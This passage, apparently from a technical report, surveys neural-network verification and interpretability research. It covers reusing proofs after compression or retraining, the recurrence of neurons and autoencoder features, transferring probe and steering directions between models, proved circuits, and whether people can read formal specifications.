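h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2 + 5)
h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1 − 5)
y = h1 − h2 − 5

Here "h1 on, h2 off" means only that the room is warmer than five degrees below the dial setting. The other two combinations that can occur require the room to be at that temperature or colder. The original network had an on/off pattern that guaranteed y > 0, but no pattern that can occur in this network does. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) calls symmetries other than reordering and scaling "hidden". It shows that a substantial set of weight settings has no hidden symmetries, but it was not known in general which networks have them.

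### Compression

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits, and pruning deletes weights or whole neurons. Both usually leave the remaining neurons in place, so neuron 17 of the compressed network is still the old neuron 17, slightly altered. An engineer can therefore keep the formula of an internal property unchanged, but the proof that the original network satisfied it relied on the exact weights and does not apply to the compressed network.

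Li and Li (2025), in *MUC-G4*, measured how many of the small facts inside a proof remain true when the network changes. Their verifier divides a problem into cases by assuming that certain neurons are on or off, and shows that no case contains a counterexample. It then drops the assumptions that weren't needed to rule out a counterexample in each case. Each case then gives, in effect, a small activation-pattern rule, such as "every input that satisfies P and turns neuron 3 off also satisfies Q".

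On quantised ACAS Xu networks, all of these facts remained true for 17.4 per cent of the proofs, at least 95 per cent of them did for another 76.8 per cent of the proofs, and at least 90 per cent did for the rest. Pruning did more damage. After Li and Li removed a fifth of the connections from small digit classifiers, at least 80 per cent of the facts remained true in 47.2 per cent of cases, but no more than a fifth did in 16.7 per cent of cases. They infer that quantisation largely preserves which neurons are on, whereas pruning can disturb the relations between neurons.

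At a survival rate of 97 per cent, the verifier would still have to deal with 30 of a proof's 1,000 cases, any of which could contain a counterexample. Starting from the old facts made verification on average 14.1 times faster for the quantised networks and 9.2 times faster for the pruned ones, though the comparison was with Li and Li's own simple solver, not a leading verifier.

Engineers can also reuse the middle condition σ of a two-step proof. Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022) do this with a program called FANC in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*.

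1. On the old network, FANC runs an example picture up to a chosen hidden layer and draws a box around the resulting values. It enlarges the box for as long as the verifier can prove that every point in it leads to the right label.
2. On the new network, it runs the same picture and stretches the box in the directions where the values have moved.
3. It checks that the new network's later layers still give the right label for the whole box, and discards any box that fails.
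4. For each set of altered pictures, it computes which values the early layers can produce. If they all lie inside a box, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the verifier continues to the output as usual.

If an attacker may change any 2-by-2 patch of pixels, one image of a handwritten digit yields 729 sets of altered images, and the same box can be used for many of them. FANC verified quantised networks up to 4.1 times faster than the same verifier without boxes, with a median of 1.55, and pruned networks up to 2.8 times faster, with a median of 1.48. These figures exclude the time needed to create the boxes. When that time is included, verifying the original network and one quantised version is between 0.99 and 2.35 times as fast as without boxes.

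FANC saves less time as the networks become less alike. For one digit classifier, it was 2.78 times as fast as the ordinary verifier with 60 per cent of the weights removed, but only 1.09 times as fast with 70 per cent removed, and slightly slower with 80 per cent removed. It also saved no time overall for ordinary local robustness, in which every pixel may change at once.

FANC carries over a good guess for σ and checks both halves of the argument again on the new network, so "proof transfer" overstates what it does. If the neurons were shuffled, the boxes would no longer fit and the verifier would have to do the full verification without them, but the answer would still be correct.

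Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, reuse the order in which the verifier divided the problem, which is even less specific. Their program, IVAN, saves the old proof as a tree in which each branching splits the problem into two cases, one where a particular neuron is on and one where it is off. One of the two cases must hold in any network, so a tree from a different network can waste time but can't cause a false proof. In their example with four neurons, verifying an updated network took nine rounds of bound calculations from scratch and three with IVAN. They also prove that the old and new trees are identical if the weights change by less than a certain amount.

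On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as an ordinary verifier on image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast on ACAS Xu. The ACAS Xu trees divide the input ranges and don't refer to neurons, so the speedup there doesn't depend on any neuron keeping its role.

*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that naively reusing boxes across many queries can slow a verifier down, even when the network stays the same. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) gives conditions under which a verifier can safely reuse combinations of assumptions it has already ruled out. Those conditions are for a fixed network whose property or input limits change.

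A proof can carry over to a different network if somebody also proves how far apart the two networks' outputs can be. This is called differential verification, and *Reference-Tail Trust* (2026) lists it as applicable to any fixed pair of networks. The proof of the temperature rule showed that y ≥ 1 whenever the room is at least one degree warmer than the dial setting. If a compressed controller's output never differs from the original's by more than 0.3, then its output is at least 0.7 in those rooms, and the machine starts. This argument works for input-output rules without examining the hidden neurons. Carrying over the neuron rule would also require bounds on the changes in h1 and h2.

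### Fine-tuning and retraining

Fine-tuning continues training from the existing weights. Each neuron keeps its position in the network, but its weights can change by any amount. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues list fine-tuning and repair among the updates IVAN is designed for, provided the architecture stays the same. An engineer can therefore keep the old formula as a candidate and try to prove it again, though this is less likely to succeed the longer training continues.

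*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how stable neurons are during training. It examined five copies of the language model GPT-2 small, each trained from different random weights, after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps. A neuron is "universal" if it has a close counterpart in another copy. Over 80 per cent of the neurons that were universal at one stage were still universal at the next, and more than 90 per cent in the last two layers. But this test checks only that a neuron still has a counterpart, not that it still responds to the same inputs. It also covers only the few neurons that were universal to begin with.

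When a network is retrained from new random weights, neurons in the same position no longer correspond, so the formula refers to arbitrary neurons unless researchers can find each old neuron's counterpart in the new network. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) tested how often that is possible when the architecture and training data stay the same. They ran 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) through five versions of GPT-2 medium trained from different random seeds. For each neuron in the first model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated with it most strongly. They then subtracted the best correlation they got after randomly mixing the other model's neurons, to allow for matches that don't depend on individual neurons. They counted a neuron as universal if the average difference exceeded 0.5.

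Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or 1.3 per cent. The share was similar for Pythia-160M and 4.2 per cent for GPT-2 small. Nandan and colleagues later found 5.7 per cent for GPT-2 small at 300,000 steps, using 5 million tokens. The share varied with the threshold, from 11.3 per cent at 0.4 to 2.4 per cent at 0.6. As *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out, the subtracted correlation may itself grow with model size, so the smaller share in the larger model may not mean that its neurons are less universal.

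The neurons that do recur are often easy to describe. One responds when the previous token contains a comma, and another responds to medical text. Switching off the universal neurons also changed the models' predictions far more than switching off all the others, according to Nandan and colleagues. A rule about one of these neurons might therefore have a counterpart after retraining. For a pattern like the one for the digit 0, with 480 neurons, the prospects are poor. If 5 per cent of them had a match, the translated pattern would keep 24 of its 480 conditions, and so loose a pattern might no longer guarantee the label. (This is only a rough guide, since nobody in these studies counted universal neurons in digit classifiers.)

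After retraining a network, an engineer can still use Geng and colleagues' method to find a new pattern, since it needs only labelled examples and a network with on/off neurons. The new pattern needs its own proof, and its usefulness has to be measured again. On a single ACAS Xu network, Geng and colleagues found patterns that covered from 7.64 to 32.43 per cent of a region where the right advice is "weak left", depending on which examples they used and whether they removed unnecessary neurons.

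Even the method may need to change for a new architecture. Many current language models use gated neurons, whose activations can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so "on" and "off" do not describe them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) counts each such neuron as two, one for each sign.

### Do learned features recur?

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers look for better units of analysis. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a long list of directions, called features, and reconstructs each activation vector of a larger model as a sum of a few of them. A rule could then refer to a feature for percentage signs, for example, instead of a neuron. But the list of features depends on the autoencoder's own random seed.

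Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired the features of two autoencoders to maximise average similarity, once by what activates each feature and once by what it adds to the reconstruction. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this standard, 42 per cent of features were shared for Pythia-160M and 30 per cent for the larger Llama 3 8B. After nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of one autoencoder's features had not appeared in any other.

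Many of the unmatched features had clear explanations in words, so an expert could approve a rule about a sensible feature that a second run of the autoencoder on the same unchanged model would not find.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had about a 75 per cent chance of reappearing in another run, and most features recurred either almost always or almost never. The 75 per cent figure is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because Gerasimov's team used smaller autoencoders and compared only what a feature adds to the reconstruction. The unstable features were active less often and mattered less to the model's predictions. Many responded to surface details such as word fragments. Together, the unstable features occupied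 much the same region of the activation space in every run, which suggests that each autoencoder divides that region differently.

Gerasimov and colleagues then pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new autoencoder from the features most likely to recur. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary autoencoder. The result is a kind of shared dictionary, but only for different analyses of one model. Nandan and colleagues cite work by Lan and others, who found significant alignment between the features of different language models.

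| Unit | What differed between runs | Share that recurred |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons of GPT-2 medium (Gurnee and colleagues) | The model's seed | 1.3% |
| Neurons of GPT-2 small (Nandan and colleagues) | The model's seed | 5.7% |
| 131,000 features of Llama 3 8B (Paulo and Belrose) | The autoencoder's seed | 30% |
| 32,000 features of Pythia-160M (Paulo and Belrose) | The autoencoder's seed | 42% |
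| 16,000 features of GPT-2 (Gerasimov and colleagues) | The autoencoder's seed | about 75% |

The language model stayed the same in the last three rows, so their higher figures don't show that features would survive retraining better than neurons do. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to imitate what a layer does to its input. In a transcoder with 32,000 features, about 9,800 recurred in a run with a different seed, and 7,600 of those were close copies of single neurons in the model. With a million features, 22,000 recurred, of which 10,500 were such copies. Many features may therefore recur because every run finds the same neurons, which retraining the language model would replace.

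Some agreement between networks can arise without any training, so recurrence across separately trained models does not prove that they learned a common concept. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) scores how well the dimensions of one model's representation recur in 162 trained vision models. Trained models averaged 0.196, against 0.030 for random noise, but untrained networks compared with one another averaged 0.223.

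### Carrying a direction into another model

Researchers can also translate a whole activation space at once, without matching individual neurons or features, as with the map from ResNet18 to CLIP. Language models allow a more direct test, because researchers can take a direction from one model and measure how well it works in another.

Such a direction has two uses. A probe calculates a score w·h from a model's activations h, for instance to tell true answers from false ones. Steering adds a direction to h in order to change what the model writes. The two uses need different translations. Suppose that an affine map estimates model A's activations from model B's:

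h_A ≈ M·h_B + b.

The score of A's probe is then

w·h_A ≈ w·(M·h_B + b) = (Mᵀw)·h_B + w·b,

so Mᵀw is the corresponding probe for B. Here Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. A steering direction has to go forwards, through a separate map from A's activations to B's.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested both on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They fitted maps between each pair of models on 12,800 neutral texts, without labels for the concepts they would later test. They then used the maps to carry directions for truthfulness and positive sentiment from each model to each of the other two.

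The carried probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe, again measured by AUROC. The target's own probe ranked about 97 per cent of positive-negative pairs correctly, so a carried probe would rank about 88 to 93 per cent correctly. That is impressive for two models from different companies, but it more than doubles the error rate. Steering directions did worse in 11 of 12 cases, keeping 44 to 93 per cent of their effect.

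The maps were rough, accounting for 48 to 70 per cent of the variation in the target's activations on neutral text but only 13 to 47 per cent on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. A probe can still work despite these errors if they mostly lie in directions that don't affect its score. The ranking test is also a weak check for a formal rule, because it doesn't depend on the cutoff between "true" and "false". A precondition such as "the truth score is above 0.4" needs a fixed threshold, which someone would have to set again for the new model.

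Earlier work mostly stayed within one family of models. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) carried steering directions from the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 to the 8-billion version, where they had similar effects in most cases. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) learned maps from small models to larger ones. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used directions from Gemma 2 2B to make the 9B version answer in other languages. This worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with few in between, so the average would be a poor guide to any one language. More recently, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) used a rotation fitted on some words to carry directions for other words between models, including from language models to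 image models.

### What a translated rule guarantees

Suppose that a verifier has proved a rule about an internal score s_A in network A:

for every input x, if s_A(x) > t, then y_A(x) > m.

An engineer replaces A with B and uses a learned map to estimate the old score from B's activations. Call the estimate s_B. To obtain a guarantee about y_B from the old proof, the engineer needs two further facts:

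- for every x, s_B(x) differs from s_A(x) by at most e;
- for every x, y_B(x) differs from y_A(x) by at most d, where d is no larger than m.

Then s_B(x) > t + e implies s_A(x) > t, which implies y_A(x) > m, and hence y_B(x) > m − d ≥ 0. So the translated rule holds with the stricter threshold t + e.

A good statistical fit establishes neither fact. It averages the error over a sample of inputs, while e and d have to hold for every input the rule covers. A map that was exact for 9,999 test inputs and somewhat wrong for one would have a nearly perfect fit, but that one input could be the counterexample. The fit of the activations also doesn't show whether B's later layers use them the same way A's did.

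A verifier could in principle prove both bounds, but it would have to analyse A and B together. It is usually simpler to treat the translated rule as a new candidate and try to prove it on B alone. That proof doesn't depend on the map's accuracy, since M and b are fixed numbers in the formula. The accuracy does affect whether the score's name still describes what it measures. If s_A measured wheels and the map is poor, the verifier may prove a correct theorem about s_B that has nothing to do with wheels.

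## Testing whether an internal property means what people say it means

A verifier can prove a theorem about a neuron without anyone knowing what the neuron stands for. But an expert who has to approve the theorem needs an interpretation of it, such as "neuron 31 is off when there is no shadow on the runway". The weakest test of an interpretation checks whether the neuron's value matches the concept on new examples. A stronger test changes the neuron's value and observes the effect on the output. The strongest test is a proof that covers every input in some region.

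In the air conditioner example, a neuron can pass the first test without affecting the output. The neuron h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) is read as "the room is warmer than the dial setting". Suppose the network also has a neuron h3 with the same incoming weights but an outgoing weight of zero. On any set of recordings, h3 is on exactly when the room is warmer than the setting, so it passes perfectly. An intervention distinguishes the two neurons. With the room at 25 degrees and the dial at 22, setting h3 to zero leaves y at 3, while setting h1 to zero lowers y to 0 and the machine doesn't start.

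Interventions can also mislead. If we set h2 to 2 in the same room, y falls to 1, but no combination of temperature and dial setting turns on both h1 and h2, so the result describes a state the network never enters. Redundant neurons can hide each other's roles. If two copies of h1 replaced it, each with an outgoing weight of one half, switching one off would leave y at 1.5. The machine would still start, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the neuron does nothing.

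A proof covers untested inputs too. For any temperatures, h1 is on if and only if x1 > x2, by the definition of ReLU. But the same proof works for h3, so it doesn't show that the network uses the neuron. A proof also requires a formula for the concept, and nobody has one for a concept like a shadow in a photograph.

### Rules for features that people have named

In 2023 Gopinath and colleagues used Prophecy's decision trees for the first kind of test, in a method called feature-guided analysis. Instead of the network's output, the tree predicts from neuron values whether a picture contains a feature that people have labelled, such as a shadow. *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (2026), a follow-up, gives an example rule in which the feature is present if neuron 31 is at most 4.32 and neuron 45 is at most 1.94.

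The original experiments used TaxiNet, a network that tracks the centre line of a runway, with 450 pictures and 12 features, and YOLOv4-Tiny, an object detector for driving, with 4,000 pictures and 8 features. Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, set out to replicate them but could not use the same networks, because Boeing owns the TaxiNet benchmark and the first team had not shared its retrained YOLOv4 network. Formica's team therefore rewrote the program and ran it on MNIST digits and on microscope images of three types of lymphoma, a blood cancer.

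For each feature, they kept the rule that covered the most training pictures without an exception. The table gives averages over the features. Confidence and recall measure how well the rule matches the feature's labels on test pictures.

| Task | Features | Confidence | Recall | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway (original) | 12 | 76.65% | 61.88% | 3.5 |
| Driving (original) | 8 | 74.25% | 32.13% | 18.1 |
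| Digits (replication) | 14 | 99.63% | 60.30% | 23.4 |
| Lymphoma (replication) | 6 | 99.37% | 46.08% | 14.0 |

The runway average includes one rule with a confidence of zero, for "no skid marks", which was true of only five training pictures. Without it, the average is about 84 per cent. One of the best runway rules uses three conditions to identify "shadow present" with 100 per cent confidence and 69 per cent recall, even though the network's task is to follow the centre line.

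Formica and colleagues conclude that the method is more precise on their benchmark than in the earlier work, but their test was much easier. Each of their features is a class the network already had to tell apart from the others, or a union of such classes. For example, "line" means the digit is a 1, 4 or 7, so every 4 counts as having a line and no 5 does, however it was written. Six of the ten rules for single digits also use the final layer's values before its activation function. These values are presumably the scores for the ten digits, so the rules largely restate the prediction, as Prophecy's rule for the digit 5 did.

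Each lymphoma label is a pathologist's diagnosis of a whole image, but the network classifies small patches. The team kept only patches that a published network classified with a score above 95 per cent, then tested a network of the same design. High confidence on these patches may therefore show little more than that the neurons match the network's own answers.

Another of their experiments works as a control, though they did not present it as one. They learned rules for all 375 sets of two, three or four digits. The rules for {0, 5} and {1, 2} had recall of 96 and 95 per cent, both with over 99 per cent confidence, compared with recall of 93 per cent for "line" and only 71 per cent for "circle" (0, 6, 8 or 9). Yet nobody would say that the network has a concept of "0 or 5". A decision tree can find a rule for almost any grouping of classes that the network separates well, so a good score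 for "line" is not evidence that any neuron detects lines.

Retraining changed how much the rules covered. When the team trained one digit network on seven different portions of the data, average confidence stayed between 99.3 and 99.6 per cent, but recall ranged from 75 to 85 per cent. Recall varied more across five lymphoma networks, from 67 to 90 per cent.

### Checking an explanation step by step

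People sometimes interpret a whole network instead of one neuron by proposing a readable program that is supposed to compute the answer in the same steps as the network. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) gives four axioms that a correct mechanistic interpretation of this kind should satisfy. The analyst divides the network and the program into the same number of steps and supplies two translations for each step, one from activations to the program's symbols and one from symbols back to activations.

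1. Prefix equivalence: after any number of steps, the network's activations translate into the symbols that the program has computed from the same input.
2. Component equivalence: if the program starts from the network's translated activations and performs one step, it gets the symbols that match the network's next activations.
3. Prefix replaceability: if the program performs the first few steps and the network finishes from the translated result, the network's answer stays the same.
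4. Component replaceability: the answer also stays the same if the program performs only one step in the middle.

Each statement must hold with probability at least 1 − ε for an input drawn from a chosen distribution. The equivalence axioms test agreement, while the replaceability axioms use interventions. Testing each step separately is not enough because errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5 per cent of inputs, and no two steps are wrong on the same input, the whole explanation is wrong on half of all inputs.

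Palumbo and colleagues tried the axioms on a small transformer they had trained on a logic problem called 2-SAT. Each input is a list of ten clauses such as "x0 or not x2", with up to five variables, and the network must determine whether some assignment of true or false to the variables makes every clause true. It was right on 99.76 per cent of test formulas. The team concluded that the first of the network's two blocks reads the clauses and the second tests assignments, of which there are at most 32. Only 34 of the 512 neurons in the second block's hidden layer noticeably affect the answer, and all of them push it towards "satisfiable".

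They compared two readings of these 34 neurons. In the simple reading, a neuron is strongly active if the formula is true under at least one assignment from a certain list. The other uses a decision tree for each neuron, which allows for assignments that lower its activation. The table gives an upper limit, with 95 per cent confidence, on how often each part of the explanation fails.

| Part of the explanation | Symbols don't match | Answer changes when the program does all steps so far |
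|---|---|---|
| Reading the clauses | 0.004% | 4.2% |
| 34 neurons, decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| 34 neurons, simple reading | 30.9% | 0.3% |

The first figure is above zero, even though the match on the test formulas was perfect, because a sample can't rule out rare failures. With no failures in n independent tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, and the team had 80,000 test formulas.

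The simple reading is much worse at predicting the neurons but slightly better at preserving the answer. A program that solved 2-SAT by a different method would also agree with this network on about 99.76 per cent of test formulas, since that is how often the network is right. Matching answers are therefore weak evidence that a reading of the neurons is correct, and the error rates for the symbols are better evidence. The 18.2 per cent figure makes the reading look worse than it is, because a single wrong neuron among the 34 counts as a failure.

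The analyst also has some freedom in translating the program's result back into activations. The team counted a neuron as active above 0.5 but set active neurons to 2 when putting the result into the network. Without this amplification, the answer changed in up to 25 per cent of cases for the decision trees and 14 per cent for the simple reading. The readings specify which neurons are active but not how strongly, and the network's answer depends on both.

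An expert can use a reading like this to judge a rule about neurons. A logician can't judge the rule "if any of these neurons is strongly active, the network answers 'satisfiable'" as written. Under the simple reading, it becomes "if the formula is true under one of these assignments, the network answers 'satisfiable'", which is correct by the definition of the problem. This second version is also network-independent.

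In a second case study, Palumbo and colleagues examined a published explanation of a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. According to the explanation, the network represents the numbers as angles and adds the angles. The explanation matched the network perfectly when the team treated intermediate values as equal if they had the same effect on everything that followed. It never matched when they instead compared the second step's values rounded to one decimal place. Whether the explanation passes depends on how coarse a comparison the analyst accepts. The network has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so checking every one would replace the statistical limit with a proof.

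### Circuits with proofs

It is impossible to check every possible picture, but a verifier can check all the pictures in a region around a given one. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses verifiers to find circuits. A circuit is a part of a network that reproduces the whole network's behaviour on some task when the remaining components are prevented from responding to the input. The components can be neurons or filters, which are small pattern detectors that a network applies across an entire picture.

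Let s(z) be the score that the network gives the correct class for a picture z, and s_C(z) the score when only the circuit C works normally. The first guarantee, input robustness, fixes the remaining components at zero and requires

|s_C(z) − s(z)| ≤ δ for every z within a distance ε of a chosen picture.

The second, patching robustness, keeps the picture x fixed and varies the components outside the circuit. These components take the values they would have on another input z, and the circuit's score for x must stay within δ of the network's for every z in a region. These values are more realistic than zeros because a real input produces all of them together. But the circuit still processes x while the other components have values from z, so there may be no single input that produces this combination.

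To check either guarantee, Hadad and colleagues join the network and the circuit into one larger network and pass it to α,β-CROWN, much as Boetius and Leue did with two copies of a network. The search for a circuit removes one component at a time and restores it if the guarantee fails without it, as in Geng and colleagues' Coarsen algorithm. The comparison method searches the same way but tests only the chosen pictures.

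| Network | Components | Size without proof | Share that turn out robust | Size with proof | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Runway | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The paper counts 31 neurons in the digit network, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 add up to 34, which also fits the percentages elsewhere in the paper. The search without proofs took less than a second on average. The search with proofs accepts only robust circuits, so all the circuits it found are robust.

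The gap in robustness is partly due to a weak baseline. Each circuit concerns three pictures of one class, and the method without proofs tested a candidate circuit on only those three. Also testing a few hundred slightly altered versions of each picture would still take far less computation than a proof and would probably reject many of the fragile circuits.

The proofs also cover very small regions, with ε = 0.01 for digits. At ε = 0.05, the proved circuits for digits contained 28.8 of the 34 neurons on average, so they hardly simplified the network. On the runway network, the circuits grew to 7.9 of the 8 filters at ε = 0.01. On CIFAR-10, the circuits proved robust to patching were also large, with 65.6 of 72 filters, and took an average of 90 minutes to find. But only 33 to 63 per cent of the circuits found on the four networks by fixing the other components at zero or at their average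 values met the patching guarantee.

The result also depends on δ and on what must stay the same. For digits, the correct class's score could change by up to 2. When the test instead required the correct class to keep at least half its original lead over the runner-up, the average proved circuit shrank from 15.8 to 12.0 neurons, and 73 per cent of the unproved circuits were robust.

A circuit may be larger than necessary even if removing any single component breaks it. Suppose the correct output is x2, and the circuit computes it by summing three components, x2, x1 and −x1. Removing either of the last two changes the output, but removing both leaves x2. One pass was enough for Coarsen, but it may not be enough here, because removing one component can break the circuit and removing another can then repair it.

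Hadad and colleagues prove that one pass is enough if adding components never breaks a circuit. They show that adding components never breaks a circuit if three conditions hold: the circuit satisfies both guarantees, the patching region contains the input region, and values that components take on different inputs can always occur together. The last condition is strong, and even the air conditioner example fails it, because h1 and h2 can each be 2 but never at the same time.

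Under the same assumption, the team can compute a lower limit on the size of any valid circuit. They look for small groups of components whose removal breaks the network, since every valid circuit must contain at least one member of each group. In tests on 50 images of digits, some of the circuits found in one pass matched this limit, so no smaller valid circuits exist.

These theorems prove that a set of neurons or filters is enough to reproduce a score near certain pictures. An engineer can use this to decide where to look, but it doesn't establish what any component means. For a picture of a bird, the proved circuit kept one first-layer filter that the unproved circuit had dropped. The team noticed that this filter responded strongly to the part of the picture where an attack had added most of its noise, and suggested that it might stabilise the signal. This explanation is based on one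 picture and needs to be tested like any other interpretation.

### Does a neuron have one meaning?

All these readings assume that the components have meanings. For years, many researchers doubted that single neurons do. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in the vision model Inception v1 responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores several unrelated concepts in the same neurons.

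If that view is right, an expert can't approve "neuron 31 is on" by itself, because the condition may cover both cats and cars. A rule with several conditions could still make sense. If one neuron responds to cats and cars and another to cats and ships, requiring both to be on selects mostly cats. Researchers would then have to test the whole precondition, as feature-guided analysis does, and naming the separate neurons would be of little use.

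In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata rejected the older view. He helped to find the circuit that introduced superposition to the field, in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. No later neuron recovers the car from that combination, so he now thinks he and his colleagues misread the circuit. He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent.

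Cammarata warns that these shares depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation is included. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He sees this as natural growth from one idea to a neighbouring one. But a neighbouring idea can be an exception to a formal rule, so an expert would need the full list of what the neuron responds to, not only its main job.

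*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and another model, given only that description, distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since random text seldom contains near misses. A neuron described as "Colorado" should also be tested on passages about Wyoming.

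They also intervened on the neurons. Switching a neuron off makes the model's predictions worse, and replacing its activations with ones simulated from the description repaired 73 per cent of the damage that the method could have repaired. Tigges and colleagues find that descriptions work best for the strongest activations, roughly the top and bottom 3 per cent, and accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

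This is a problem for activation patterns, which count a neuron as on whenever its value is above zero. Much of that range consists of weak activations, where the descriptions are least reliable. If the result also holds for the networks that people verify, a rule with a high threshold, such as "neuron 31 is above 5", would be easier to interpret than "neuron 31 is on", though it would cover fewer inputs.

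Another way to give a neuron one meaning is to ask what it contributes to the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both when the text concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron activates doesn't mention John.

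What the neuron adds to the output helps explain why a postcondition about the output should hold. But for a precondition such as "if this neuron is strongly active", the expert has to know which inputs it selects, and here it selects texts about both hacking tools and the Bible. Shone and Dunlap therefore offer less support for using neurons as preconditions than their 1 per cent figure suggests. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, so switching off one neuron may have little effect even if the interpretation of that neuron is correct.

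Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that single neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An engineer with labelled examples can therefore usually write a more accurate precondition with a trained characteriser, like the one Cheng and colleagues used for right bends, than with one well-chosen neuron.

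Even if most neurons are readable, rules that contain many of them may not be. The digit rules in Formica and colleagues' replication have about 23 conditions on average. If each condition independently had a 90 per cent chance of involving a neuron with one main meaning, all 23 would do so in only 9 per cent of rules. For a rule with three conditions, like the one for shadows, the chance would be 73 per cent. (Cammarata's estimate is for a language model, so these figures are only illustrative.)

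The number of neurons involved in a model's behaviour is also in dispute. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model as sparsely as the learned features of sparse autoencoders do. Tigges and colleagues report that switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations they tested raised their model's prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on added loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a much larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A rule with a condition for each of those neurons would be too long for any expert to review, even if every neuron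 had a clear name.

These counts don't settle how many meanings a neuron has. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90 per cent estimate directly.

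## Experts as judges of specifications

Once people understand a rule, an expert in the field has to decide whether it is right. The temperature rule for the air conditioner could be wrong in three ways. The formula might not match what the landlord meant. With "y ≥ 0" in place of "y > 0", for example, a machine that never starts would satisfy it. The landlord might have meant the wrong thing, such as a one-degree margin that is too wide for a room where a pharmacist stores medicines. Or the rule might leave out a case that matters, such as the open windows. Each fault needs its own check, since a pharmacist who can judge the margin might still misread the formula.

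### How well people read formal rules

Researchers often claim that people can read formal specifications. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, found 25 papers that made this claim about temporal logic, a family of languages for rules about events over time. None of the papers had tested the claim on anyone other than their own authors.

Siu and colleagues then ran a test with 62 people, most of them new to formal methods. The participants read rules for robots playing capture the flag on a grid. The rules were in signal temporal logic (STL), which can require a condition to hold throughout a period or at some moment within it. For example, a robot might have to reach the flag at some point in the first 20 steps and keep away from opponents the whole time. Participants chose one of three answers: every plan that obeys the rules wins, at least one plan that obeys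 them can lose, or no plan can obey them.

Participants got 13.6 of 30 answers right on average, or 45 per cent. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants were usually right about the valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people found one winning plan and stopped looking.

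Participants saw some rules as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference, so unfamiliar symbols don't explain the result. The rules were also short, no more than a paragraph of text according to MIT News. The 13 participants who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong.

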